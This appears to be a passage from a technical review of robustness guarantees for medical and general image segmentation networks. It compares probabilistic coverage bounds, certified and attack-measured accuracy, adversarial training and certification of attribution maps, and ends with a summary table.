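SegCertify's guarantee applies to a vote, and Massena and colleagues give one for a specially built network. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for existing, unmodified networks, but only for input changes drawn at random.

In the main experiments, a geometric shape encloses the logits produced by 4,000 random alterations of an image, such as darkening some of its bright pixels by varying amounts. The shape is then enlarged until the logits from at most one of 8,000 further alterations fall outside it. A pixel counts as robust if the same class has the highest logit throughout the enlarged shape.

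If the shape missed 0.1% of random alterations, we would expect about 8 of the 8,000 to fall outside it, and the chance of seeing at most one outside would be about 0.3%. Hashemi and colleagues can therefore be 99.7% confident that the shape covers at least 99.9% of random alterations.

The networks had between 5 and 66 million parameters. The analysis took 5.6 minutes on average for a U-Net with 15 million parameters that outlines lungs in X-rays. The largest network needed a simpler version of the method, with 99% coverage instead of 99.9%.

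This guarantee covers random alterations, such as dark spots from a faulty detector, and is much weaker against a deliberate search. If one alteration in a million erased a tumour from the predicted map, the guarantee would still hold, but gradient ascent might find that alteration in a few steps. Tumlin and colleagues, who include the method in their tool, likewise note that the shape may leave out the outputs of some inputs, so the result is not a proof for all inputs.

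### What attacks can measure

Researchers can also test a network by attacking it and measuring its accuracy. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack might lower it further. A certificate proves a lower bound.

Massena and colleagues compared the measured and certified accuracy of one of their speed-limited networks on 500 photographs of pets. To measure accuracy under attack, they used three attacks designed for segmentation and kept the most damaging result for each photograph. The network was very robust in practice, but the gap between its measured and certified accuracy grew with the size of the change to the photograph, so the true worst case is less certain for larger changes. Part of the gap comes from the certificate, which allows for changes to the logits that no real image could cause, and part may come from the attacks failing to find the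 most damaging changes.

Weak attacks make a network look more robust than it is. If one attack changes 200 of 1,000 correct labels and a better one changes 700, accuracy under attack drops from 80% to 30%, although the network hasn't changed. This explains the overestimates that Croce and colleagues reported for segmentation networks.

Attacks on segmentation networks are easy to underestimate. The cross-entropy described earlier gives most weight to mislabelled pixels. This helps an ascent towards a target mask, but an attacker trying to increase the cross-entropy puts most of the effort into pixels that are already wrong and leaves correct labels unchanged.

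Adversarial training produces robustness that is measured but not certified. The attack that Sandoval-Segura used to test adversarially trained networks could change each value by 0.03. On a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, these changes can add up to a distance of 27, about 150 times SegCertify's radius of 0.17. Researchers can therefore measure robustness to much larger changes than certificates cover, but a network that scores well may still fail against a better attack.

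### From labels to explanations

Niazi and colleagues cite work that extends smoothing from certifying labels to certifying attribution maps and circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Attribution maps suit smoothing because a program can compute one for each noisy copy of an image and take a vote on which pixels matter.

A similar vote on synthetic inputs would need a complete ascent for every copy of the starting image. With 100 copies and 1,000 steps each, that is 100,000 backward passes, which is a lot of compute but feasible for a small network. The vote could be on whether each pixel ends up light or dark. A certificate of this kind would show that small changes to the starting image can't alter the pattern, but not that the pattern is faithful to the network.

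The closest existing guarantees of robustness to a feature cover transformations described by a few numbers. Fischer and colleagues replaced random noise with random rotations for a network that labels the parts of three-dimensional objects, given as point clouds. The network kept an accuracy of 69% with a guarantee against rotation. A liver-tumour network could in principle get a similar guarantee for the stretching test described earlier, with the stretch factor in place of the angle. That would be much stronger evidence of robustness to shape than a flat curve during gradient ascent, although it would depend on how realistically the program filled in the surrounding tissue.

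| Meaning of robustness | Proved | Only measured | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to a feature | Labels of object parts stay the same under a range of rotations, with a small error rate | How much the output changes when researchers vary a tumour's shape, size or brightness | Whether the flat curves in the liver study mean that the network ignores those features |
| Adversarial robustness | Labels stay the same within a small distance of a given image, for small U-Nets, smoothed networks and speed-limited networks | Accuracy under particular attacks, often with much larger changes | The true worst case between the certificate and the best attack |
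| Stability | The label certificates do not cover repeated ascents | On classifiers, resolution and other settings can greatly change a synthetic input | Whether other seeds would lead to the same reading of a segmentation network |
| Faithfulness | The highest and lowest responses alone cannot guarantee a useful prediction for other images | On classifiers, synthetic inputs help people predict responses, but usually less than real photographs do | Whether synthetic inputs help radiologists predict how a tumour network treats real scans |
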